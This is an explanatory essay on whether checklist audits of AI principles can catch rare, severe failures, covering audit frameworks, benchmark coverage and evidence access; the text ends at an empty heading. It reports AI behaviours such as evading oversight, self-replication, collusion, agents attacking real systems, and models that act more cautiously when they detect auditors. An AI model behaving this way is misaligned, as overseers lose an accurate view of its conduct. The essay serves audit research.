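# Can checklist audits of AI principles detect rare, high-severity failures?

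## What principle audits are and what counts as a rare, severe failure

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against a stated standard. Many current standards began as statements of principle. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, published guidelines with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI": human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Singapore's equivalent has eleven principles. Such headings give an auditor little to check, so public bodies and researchers rewrote them as lists of questions that someone could answer about a particular system.

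A principle audit scores an AI system or its developer against a list of principles. Each item is a criterion with its own score or pass mark. The assessor, often the developer, gathers evidence on each criterion, marks it, and combines the marks into a profile, a grade or a pass. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 34 papers about evaluating trustworthy AI and found that the field depends mainly on self-assessment and that its metrics are inconsistent, even where similar industries use similar methods.

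An audit of this kind can clearly show that a company has no privacy policy, or that a model does worse for one group of people than for another. It is much less clear whether such an audit can reveal a failure that almost never happens but does grave harm when it does.

### Three audits in use

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned an audit checklist from an outside expert, Gemma Galdon Clavell. Under Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), an auditor examines the system with the team that built it. Inspectors from data protection authorities can use the same list. The audit starts with a model card, a short document on the model's purpose, data and performance, and continues with more than a hundred questions. Most concern records, such as whether the data sources are documented, whether the organisation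 has appointed a data protection officer and whether a version history exists. A few bear on rare failures, such as whether the test plan covers extreme cases and whether anyone has assessed the system in unexpected environments. The auditor looks for evidence behind each answer, marks key documents as available or not, and runs statistical tests for bias. The audit leads to an internal report with proposed fixes, a public report and periodic follow-ups, but no score. The companion paper *Proposal for Algo-scores* (2024) sketches a letter grade, modelled on the energy labels on refrigerators, that rises as the developer completes certain exercises and supplies the supporting documents.

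In July 2020, the Commission's expert group released *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), a self-assessment based on the group's own seven requirements. The organisation that develops, buys or runs the system fills it in through a web tool. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give examples, such as whether the developer red-teamed the system (had people attack it on purpose to find its weaknesses) and whether there is a stop button or other safe way to abort an operation. The user picks from set options or types an answer, and the tool draws a spider diagram with one arm per requirement and lists recommended steps. It does not show how much each question counts or what happens to the typed answers.

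How reliable a Yes is depends on the person giving it. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on AI ethics assurance, criticizes most of the questions as simple yes/no checks. A conscientious developer can support the answers with substantial evidence. For robustness, *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests red-team reports, stress tests and predefined fail-safe rules. But in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to an automatic braking system and observed that ALTAI leaves the developer to argue that the measures taken are sufficient.

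*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes a system that estimates age from dental X-rays. Its lowest marks were for human agency and oversight (3.66) and for societal and environmental well-being (3.75). The developers added a disclaimer to the software affirming respect for human autonomy, called for more attention to environmental effects, and judged that the other five requirements needed no further change. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a voice assistant for industry that scored lowest on the same two requirements, and the assessment tool offered no recommendations for either. Two cases are far too few to draw conclusions from, but it is an odd coincidence that such different products had the same weakest areas. The questionnaire may shape the scores as much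 as the system does.

AI Verify comes from a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and developers, internal compliance teams and outside auditors can all use it. By its own tallies, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency and one for explainability. Each check specifies a desired outcome, a process meant to achieve it, and the evidence that would show the process exists. The company ticks Yes, No or N/A and can elaborate. For one robustness check, testers add typos, synonyms or stray punctuation to the prompts in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and see whether the score drops. For another, the desired outcome is a review of whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences, and the evidence listed in the framework's full text is a model card describing intended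 uses, risks and limitations.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) presents results for a mock credit-risk model, assessed under an earlier version of AI Verify with 85 process checks. The imaginary company answered Yes to 32 of them, No to 29 and Not Applicable to 24. The summary gives "3 / 3" for technical tests, which means only that all three finished running. In one test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% after the tool perturbed the data. The report notes this drop eight pages after the summary and recommends fixes.

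### Model, deployed system, company

These lists mix questions about different objects. Galdon Clavell distinguishes the model (the trained algorithm), the system (the whole technology around it) and the process that runs from incoming data to a decision and its use. For a transport service, the model might predict demand, while the system includes the app, the data pipelines and the pricing that responds to the prediction.

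Auditing a model usually means running benchmarks on it in a controlled setting before release. These tests miss failures that arise only when the model has, for example, a live internet connection or the power to make payments. An audit of a deployed system includes those connections, the users and the safeguards. For AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), outside testing firms examined applications that organisations were already running. The UK government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* covers both validating models under controlled conditions and monitoring live systems for drift, a gradual change in their inputs or performance.

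Other audits assess the company. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness, and the AI Safety Index grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. An auditor assessing a company may never see its product run. But a company's habits carry over to systems it has not built yet, which tests of its current systems cannot examine.

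### Rare, severe and triggered

A rare, severe failure is a behaviour that occurs in a tiny share of uses and causes grave or irreversible harm when it occurs. This excludes a chatbot that misspells a name once in a million replies, because nobody needs an audit to catch so minor an error, and one that insults every tenth user, because any tester will quickly find the problem. AI Verify also lists probability of harm and severity of harm as separate entries in the risk assessment that companies complete.

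There is no exact cutoff for "tiny", but a workable standard is that the audit's ordinary tests would probably not include a single case. A failure that meets this standard can still happen often. If it occurs once in 100,000 uses, a service with ten million uses a day would produce about a hundred failures daily. Irreversibility matters because nobody can correct the harm after the first occurrence reveals the problem.

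The overall rate is how often a failure occurs across all uses. For many failures this figure is the product of two others. A triggering condition is the kind of situation in which the failure becomes likely, and the conditional rate is how often the failure occurs once that condition is present. If the failure occurs only under its triggering condition, then

overall rate = chance of the triggering condition × conditional rate

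If the failure can also occur without the condition, the full sum includes the chance that the condition is absent times the failure rate when it is absent.

The braking system that Borg and colleagues studied illustrates the multiplication. SMIRK, a research prototype, is meant to stop a car before it hits a pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from impact, a camera image goes to a neural network, and the car brakes if the network identifies a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged the main hazard to be braking for "ghosts", because a human driver can still brake when the system misses someone, but a sudden stop for nothing risks a crash from behind. A ghost stop requires the radar to report an imminent collision with something that is not a pedestrian, and the network to classify it as one. The first may seldom happen on most roads, but the second may happen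 nearly every time with one particular object, perhaps a life-size cardboard figure at a bend.

Suppose two systems each fail once in 100,000 uses. System A fails at random, so every use carries the same small risk. System B fails only in one unusual situation, which arises once in 95,000 uses and causes a failure 95% of the time. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary uses has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure in either system. But a tester who knows or guesses System B's weak spot can recreate that situation and have a 95% chance of exposing the failure in a single run. System A has no such situation to recreate, so another 1,000 runs add only about one percentage point to the chance of seeing a failure. Real failures mostly lie between these extremes, occurring perhaps 5% or 30% of the time in the situations that trigger them.

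The conditional rate stays with the system wherever it is used, but the chance of the triggering condition depends on who uses the system and where. If a new customer uses System B in a place where the odd situation arises once in 95 uses, the failure becomes a thousand times more common with no change to the code. Triggering conditions can also cluster, which an average over all uses doesn't show. One wrong setting can put many copies of a system into the same unusual situation at once, as a misconfigured test environment did in some of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems.

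### What it takes to detect a failure

Detection probability is the chance that an audit flags a failure the system has. A high detection probability proves little on its own, because an auditor who fails every system will flag every dangerous one. An audit detects a failure only if it flags systems that have the failure more often than systems that don't. Otherwise, its result is not evidence about whether a system has the failure.

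Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds after the audit = odds before × (chance of this result if the failure is present ÷ chance of this result if it is absent)

Suppose one system in ten has a certain dangerous flaw, so the odds of the flaw are 1 to 9. If an audit fails 30% of the flawed systems and 30% of the sound ones, the ratio of those rates is 1, and a failed audit leaves the probability of the flaw at 10%. If an audit fails 60% of the flawed systems and 20% of the sound ones, the ratio is 3, and a failed audit raises the probability to 25%. A pass on that audit halves the odds and lowers the probability to about 5%.

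When failures are rare, passing an audit is usually weak evidence that a system is free of the flaw. If an audit has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw, as in the 1,000 ordinary runs above, and never raises a false alarm, then failing it proves the flaw exists. But 99% of flawed systems will pass, and a pass lowers the probability of the flaw only from 10% to 9.9%.

This definition does not require the auditor to witness the failure. If firms that keep careful risk records also build fewer dangerous systems, then poor records are a reason for some suspicion. That inference is only as good as the correlation behind it, which someone has to measure. An auditor also cannot tell from a record-keeping score what the failure would be or when to expect it.

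### What the audits promise, and where a failure gets lost

Nobody designed these three instruments to find rare catastrophes, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to do so. The High-Level Expert Group presents ALTAI as a basis for self-evaluation that helps organisations understand what risks their systems might create. The EDPB's *AI Auditing* project aimed to evaluate whether AI systems comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to help authorities inspect them. AI Verify lets companies demonstrate responsible practice to customers, and Galdon Clavell's letter grade would help buyers compare products. These instruments are also useful when a system does cause harm, because a version history and a named person in charge make it far easier to trace what went wrong and hold someone to account. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that "the most thorough auditing methodology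 can still miss things" and recommends that high-risk systems also undergo an adversarial audit, in which the auditor gathers data on the running system's effects from outside, for instance with fake user profiles.

Problems arise when other people rely on the result for more than this. Borg and colleagues expected assessments like ALTAI to become a condition of doing business with carmakers. A carmaker that sees a high mark under "technical robustness and safety" will reasonably assume that it covers the product's worst possible failures, including a ghost stop on a motorway.

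Problems with the criteria, evidence, sampling or scoring could keep that failure from affecting the audit's verdict. The list may have no criterion about braking for pedestrians who are not there, because its writers were thinking of missed pedestrians. If it does, the supplier may meet it with a document describing SMIRK's "safety cage", a component that rejects camera images unlike those in the training data, without anyone watching the cage at work. Testers may drive the car for a thousand runs without ever passing the cardboard figure. Or the car may brake hard for the figure and the tester may record a fail, but high marks for privacy and transparency still carry the total over the pass line.

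## How the criteria are chosen, and which failures they leave out

The people who write an audit's criteria decide which failures an auditor looks for before anyone tests a system. They usually work from principles, laws and records of past failures. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a useful example because its list covers extreme failures in unusual detail.

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The article does not specify which tests would satisfy it. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code to supply that detail, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary,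 and the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

The list was partly negotiated. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The drafters settled on five broad types of risk to consider and four specific risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes these four as a mandatory minimum, since developers must also identify any other systemic risks their own model poses.

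Researchers have more freedom in choosing criteria. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) listed 20 technical gaps that can put a company in breach of the AI Act. They searched the engineering literature for ways technical requirements fail in practice, matched each one to an article of the Act and a questionnaire item, and confirmed that it appeared in real questionnaires from six families of AI system. The last step removes criteria that nobody would ever use, but also any failure that no company has yet had reason to write down.

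### What "robustness" loses on the way to a test

The European Commission expert group's 2019 guidelines include the heading "technical robustness and safety", which is broad enough to cover almost any dangerous malfunction, including a car that brakes for a cardboard figure. Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only of systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Driouich and colleagues list six possible gaps in robustness. The company may not have defined robust behaviour, or may not have run adversarial tests, which use inputs designed to make the system fail. The system may not give a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. The company may also have left known sources of bias unaddressed, failed to monitor for drift, or provided no fallback for when the system breaks down. These are all sensible things to check, but they mostly concern missing practices,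 and a carmaker could close all six gaps without discovering the problem with the cardboard figure.

The next step is to turn a practice, such as adversarial testing, into a question. The company answers it and adds a note on its evidence. The software that Driouich and colleagues built scans the answer and note for keywords. Some keywords signal a gap, and others rule one out unless a word such as "roadmap" or "partially" qualifies them. A language model handles the ambiguous cases. On 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, the software scored 0.831 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, while the best alternative scored 0.533. But the software's input is the company's own account of its testing, so it may be unable to distinguish a weak set of attacks from a strong one.

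The last step is to choose a specific test, such as AI Verify's check with typos in benchmark questions, described earlier. At this point, "robustness" means steady average accuracy when the input is slightly messy. A wrong answer about a capital city counts as much as a wrong answer about a drug dose. For an AI agent that makes payments, the test doesn't measure what happens when a transfer fails halfway through.

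Auditors do need criteria this definite. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* gives the example of a principle that forbids a model to help build CBRN weapons. The principle alone doesn't make clear whether the model may give general facts about such weapons, so two auditors could reasonably mark the same model differently. A narrow test removes that disagreement, but it leaves out every failure its designers didn't have in mind.

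### Listed coverage and tested coverage

Listed coverage is the share of known failure types that the criteria name. Tested coverage is the share that some test in the audit could reveal. Suppose researchers know of 20 ways an AI agent can do grave harm. If the criteria name 16 of them but the tests could reveal only 4, listed coverage is 80% and tested coverage is 20%. Someone who reads only the headings of the audit report will see the 80%. Tested coverage can be higher than listed coverage, because a tester who explores freely may find a failure that no criterion names.

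The Code's list covers severe failures well. The text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, names 14 capabilities and 10 propensities (behavioural tendencies) as possible sources of systemic risk. The capabilities include evading human oversight, self-replication, automating AI research, and self-reasoning, which covers a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated. The propensities include harmful resistance to goal modification, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness". The list is not meant to be exhaustive.

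The listed items can contribute to failures but are not failures themselves. A model that can copy itself to another computer may never do so, but an auditor who has no test for that ability will struggle to assess the failure. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into working risk management, and developers have wide latitude in choosing their tests. Finding out how many of the listed items existing tests measure would require going through the tests.

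### What six public benchmarks measure

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, did this in August 2025 for 194,955 benchmark questions. They began with public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They set aside tests of coding and mathematics, which have little direct bearing on safety, and settled on six:

- MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects (115,700 questions)
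- BBQ, a test of social bias (58,492)
- CommonsenseQA, on everyday reasoning (10,962)
- BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks (6,511)
- Humanity's Last Exam, written by experts (2,500)
- TruthfulQA, which invites models to repeat common misconceptions (790)

Humanity's Last Exam did not appear in the companies' documents. Prandi and colleagues added it to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

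Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, classified the whole collection of questions after its labels were compared with human labels on a sample of 597. Researchers with backgrounds in AI safety, ethics and regulation first labelled the sample with the capabilities and propensities that each question tests. More than one researcher labelled each question in a fifth of the sample to measure their agreement, and they settled differences by discussion. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini came closest to the human labels. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

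The working list had 13 capabilities and nine propensities, slightly fewer than the published Code. It left out capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, and it merged two kinds of misalignment into one. The table gives some of the counts Prandi and colleagues reported. The last column shows each item's share of the relevant questions, averaged across the six benchmarks. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question could receive several labels.

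| Item on the list | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Goal-pursuing or power-seeking | 15 | 0.1% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
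| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Hallucination here means stating falsehoods as fact. The first three zeros are for capabilities central to loss of control. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the items under the Code's four main risks and found 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, relevant to loss of control. Even this figure overstates the benchmarks' coverage, because 813 of the 844 questions are about misalignment, and most of those are from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. The other 31 cover the rest of the loss-of-control category.

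Some of the large question counts also overstate how well a failure is covered. MMLU supplied more than 88,000 of the hallucination questions because any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. Harmful manipulation accounts for 88.2% of all questions, mainly because Prandi and colleagues counted hallucination and bias towards it. Only 642 questions concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

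"Reliability" has the same problem as "robustness". In BIG-Bench Hard it means consistent performance on difficult problems, and in MMLU it means similar performance across academic subjects. None of the six benchmarks systematically tests whether a model gives the same answer when asked again later, handles small changes to its input, or still performs well as a task becomes more complex. An auditor could cite more than 36,000 questions on reliability and still have no evidence about any of these three abilities.

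Prandi and colleagues argue that the zero counts would hold even with a fair amount of classification error. They are probably right, but the comparison with human labels is weak support. The whole collection has only five autonomy questions, so the sample of 597 very probably contained none. The same would be true of questions about evading oversight if only a handful existed. The kappa scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether Gemini would classify such a question correctly. A better reason to believe the zeros is that the benchmarks are essentially written exams, and a model can hardly evade oversight by answering a multiple-choice question. To observe that behaviour, a tester needs a task, some tools, and an overseer for the model to evade.

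The study's main limit is that Prandi and colleagues left out developers' own dangerous-capability tests and the often confidential work of outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo. Their six benchmarks also exclude SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that appears in their survey of company documents and that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of the kind of testing omitted, including cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could generate and CBRN tests that allowed five attempts at a task. Bench-2-CoP therefore describes a set of popular public benchmarks, and a developer with good private tests may have far higher tested coverage. Prandi and colleagues reply that private tests are not part of a standard framework for public accountability. That is a fair point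 about what outsiders can verify, but it doesn't address whether the developer would have found the flaw.

### Newer tests for loss of control

Public testing has since improved. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. They matched each benchmark to a risk by identifying the specific harm it measures and then deciding which risk that harm belongs to. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in an invented workplace scenario with background documents and pressure to complete a task. Loss of control now has a public set of tests, with results anyone can inspect.

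The set is still lopsided. Of the 12,039 responses that two AI judges both graded, 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control. These figures exclude responses that a fixed rule could mark. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven, that some harms may be missing, and that invented scenarios cannot reproduce the full range of real use. They also asked 21 people to try the dashboard. Twenty reported understanding what the score represented, but only ten reported understanding what it did not represent. The carmaker's mistake from the previous section therefore persisted on a page designed to prevent it.

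*Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests agents over several turns of conversation and checks whether an unsafe result persists in what they produce. In its loss-of-control scenarios, attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time. This shows how high the failure rate can be when a tester creates the right conditions, which adding more exam questions would not have revealed. Because the scenarios apply deliberate pressure, the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in everyday work.

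### Where compliance checkers stop

The difference between naming a duty and testing for it also appears in compliance checkers, online tools that help companies work out what the AI Act requires of them. These checkers are simpler than a full audit, but a small company may use little else. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 compliance checkers. They chose 12 that were open to the public, performed an actual assessment, had some following, and relied on the final text of the Act. Two researchers checked each tool against 18 articles of the Act. They also ran six invented cases, including emotion recognition at work, CV screening and a spam filter, through the eight tools that use questionnaires, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

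Ten of the 12 tools covered Articles 5 and 6, which deal with banned practices and with whether a system is high-risk. Nine covered the rule for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, but only six covered the duties for those models. Coverage was lowest for fundamental-rights assessments and registration, at three tools each. Four or five tools covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which include risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's earlier answers covered none of those seven articles.

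Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of information required. A few questions can establish that a company screens CVs, and therefore that its system is high-risk. Judging whether the system is robust requires evidence about data, tests and security controls. Many of these tools set out only to classify, so it would be unfair to call every missing article a defect. The danger is that a company will take its risk label to mean that the checking is finished.

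A tool can count as covering an article without using any evidence of how a model behaves. Of the 12 tools, four covered Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and only COMPL-AI, an academic project, bases its score on how a model performed on benchmarks. Two of the other three are chatbots that can discuss the article with the user, and the third compares a company's documentation with a checklist. Tao and colleagues also found no tool that explicitly checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent before it reached a conclusion.

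### Failures that nobody has listed

Both measures of coverage count known failure types, so an audit could score 100% on each and still miss a type that nobody has thought of. The usual reply is that people can extend the list after every incident, though critics usually object that the audit would still always miss the first case of a new type.

The reply is strongest where failures recur and the first one is survivable. Developers who sign the Code must consider serious incidents and near misses, including information about similar models, when they compile their list of risks, so one company's bad experience can protect the others. Near misses are especially valuable because they can reveal a new type of failure before it does grave harm. But some failures may give no such warning, and if the first one does irreversible harm, a criterion added afterwards can't help the people harmed.

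A result from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough idea of how often the next failure will be new:

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all cases seen

If a register held 50 severe incidents and ten of them were the only one of their type, there would be roughly a 20% chance that the next incident would be of a new type. This estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones. AI models keep gaining abilities and people keep using them for new kinds of work, so the true chance is probably higher.

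How quickly the criteria are updated also matters. A signatory must reassess its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss gives it reason to. The Code itself may change more slowly, since the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A new criterion also may not cover variations of the failure that prompted it. For example, a test that recreated the misconfigured environment from the 2026 incidents with AI agents would catch a repeat, but might miss an agent that reached the internet by another route.

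A checklist can include a failure before its first case, so the objection goes too far when it assumes that lists can only follow incidents. The Code's drafters included self-replication because they could reason about what a more capable model might do. Developers who sign the Code must also write scenarios for each systemic risk, and can draw on forecasts and expert interviews. But listing a failure doesn't ensure that anyone builds a test for it, as the zeros in Bench-2-CoP show.

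To help catch failures that nobody foresaw, an audit can include an open-ended criterion, such as whether anyone carried out unscripted red teaming. The Code similarly requires developers' evaluations to include open-ended testing intended to find unexpected behaviours. This improves on a purely scripted audit. Repeating scripted tests cannot reveal a failure that none of them could trigger, but a skilled person who is free to improvise has at least some chance of finding it.

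How much chance depends on details that a Yes does not convey. Two people trying out odd prompts for an afternoon are doing unscripted red teaming, and so is a specialist team that spends a month with the model and all its tools. The Code's appendices, in the Future of Life Institute copy, contain better questions for an auditor to borrow:

- Did the testers have enough time? The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods.
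- Could they use a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible?
- Did the test conditions, including the tools available to the model, match its expected use?
- Did qualified outsiders take part?

Even with good answers, the auditor cannot calculate coverage, because nobody knows how many failure types remain undiscovered. If the criterion is only that red teaming took place, a company gets a Yes even when the red team finds a severe failure. The auditor therefore needs a second criterion that covers what the testers found and what the company did about it.

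## What evidence auditors collect

Suppose an auditor asks whether outside testers attacked the system before release. The company can support its "yes" with the testing firm's invoice or with transcripts of the attacks. The invoice is process evidence, which includes policies, records and statements about how a company builds and manages a system. The transcripts are behavioural evidence, which shows what the system does when someone runs it, so only they could contain a failure.

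Most audits collect mainly documents. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, compared thirteen frameworks for auditing AI, including ALTAI, and found that they still rely mainly on documents and lack continuous monitoring. Logs from running systems are rarely linked to the claims they could support. Lupo and colleagues were arguing for their own framework, but their description fits the three audits described earlier, whose questions are mostly about records.

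An invented example helps to compare the kinds of evidence. An AI agent that pays a company's invoices has a fault that nobody at its developer knows about. When the bank's confirmation fails to arrive, which happens once in 50,000 payments, the agent sometimes pays again and keeps paying until the account is empty.

### Statements and policies

The weakest evidence is the developer's own statement that its agent handles failed transfers safely. It could reveal the repeated payments only if someone at the company knew about them and chose to admit it, so even an honest statement can mislead the auditor. Outside auditors may also depend on such statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for the leading AI developers, and at the lowest level auditors take the company's word largely at face value.

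An auditor can tell from a written policy, without running the agent, that the company's plans lack a safeguard, such as a limit on how much the agent may spend in an hour. But if the policy includes that limit, the auditor still doesn't know whether anyone programmed it into the agent.

The most ambitious policies of this kind are frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Researchers scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than optional ones.

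Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision for each one would score 54%.

Companies scored close to zero for having a process, such as open-ended red teaming, to discover kinds of risk that weren't already on their lists. None scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 mentioned that red teaming might turn up something new, but did not commit to looking for it. Companies scored a little better on plans to watch for new kinds of risk after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50%, while nine of the twelve scored 10% or less.

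The researchers warn that they scored only whether commitments were present, not how good they were or what the company did in practice. A company could earn high marks for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The scoring could also miss work a company has done, because it covered only the frameworks. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper.

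The choice of documents can change the ranking. In this exercise, Meta (21%) scored just above Google DeepMind (20%), but in another assessment, AI Lab Watch, DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. The scores are also dated, since Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the scoring ended.

Given the near-zero scores, an auditor who checks one of these companies against its own framework will find almost no commitments to look for unknown failures. People at these companies may still be looking for such failures.

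### Records, and what only they can show

Release checklists, decision records and incident reports can show whether the company followed its policy. The auditor of the payment agent might discover from them that engineers changed its retry settings in March but last tested it in January. The records would then identify an untested version, even though they don't describe a repeated payment.

Records can mislead when people write them for the auditor. Someone can sign a checklist without reading it, and minutes of a safety review don't show whether the reviewers would have recognised the fault. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who produced each document and what incentives the writer had, and to interview staff in several departments about how decisions happen in practice.

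For some purposes, though, records are better than tests. A tester examines only the system the company provides, but leading developers have many others, including research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit treats the most visible system as typical of them all. No test of the public product would reveal a riskier version that only the company's engineers use, but a list of deployments or records of how the company used its computing hardware might.

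Company records can also show an auditor that monitoring is missing, for example that there is no spending alarm and nobody on call at night. The auditor can't learn from a thousand flawless test payments whether anyone would notice if the next one went wrong. Monitoring matters most for severe failures, because the harm depends partly on how quickly someone stops them. The agent does far less damage if an alarm halts it after the second payment than if it runs until morning.

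### Tests by the developer and by outsiders

The repeated payment could first appear in the developer's test results if some test withholds the bank's confirmation. If no test does, the tests don't cover this failure, however many other payments the agent handles correctly.

Test results also depend on choices that are easy to mistake for technical necessities. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When a model refuses a task that tests for a dangerous capability, testers don't know whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted such refusals as successful completions, which risked overstating the danger. A developer that counted them as failures could report a safer model from the same transcripts. OpenAI disclosed its choice, but Martino Lena objects that nothing in the card distinguishes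 it from a purely technical decision.

A developer can also publish its best results and play down the rest. Even an accurate result may be out of date, because a new tool, a looser filter or a changed instruction can alter how the same model behaves. Sometimes a system fails even though every part passes its own test. In the payment agent, for example, the model may correctly report that a transfer is unconfirmed and the payment software may correctly retry it, but together they can repeat the transfer until the account is empty.

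Outside evaluators can choose tests the developer would have avoided, and they have less reason to hide a bad result. How much they can find depends on their access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some view of the system's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view of them. Brundage and colleagues report that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had black-box access and only a few got to see a model before release. Most assessments were one-off and done under confidential contracts whose terms the developer could heavily influence.

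Access to files may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. This would solve much of the access problem but could make the auditors less independent. Chiodo expects auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise their new friends, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

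Anthropic would also keep the right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Allowing these redactions is reasonable, but they could easily affect reports of severe failures, since details of how to trigger them are often security-sensitive.

Brundage and colleagues suggest more conventional protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait out a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. For the more demanding audits, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

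This evidence can mislead if the model behaves differently for auditors than for other users. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that leading models adapt their behaviour to the user's apparent identity. Its researchers varied that identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when users appeared to be from AI labs. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer reveal this.

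### Logs of real use

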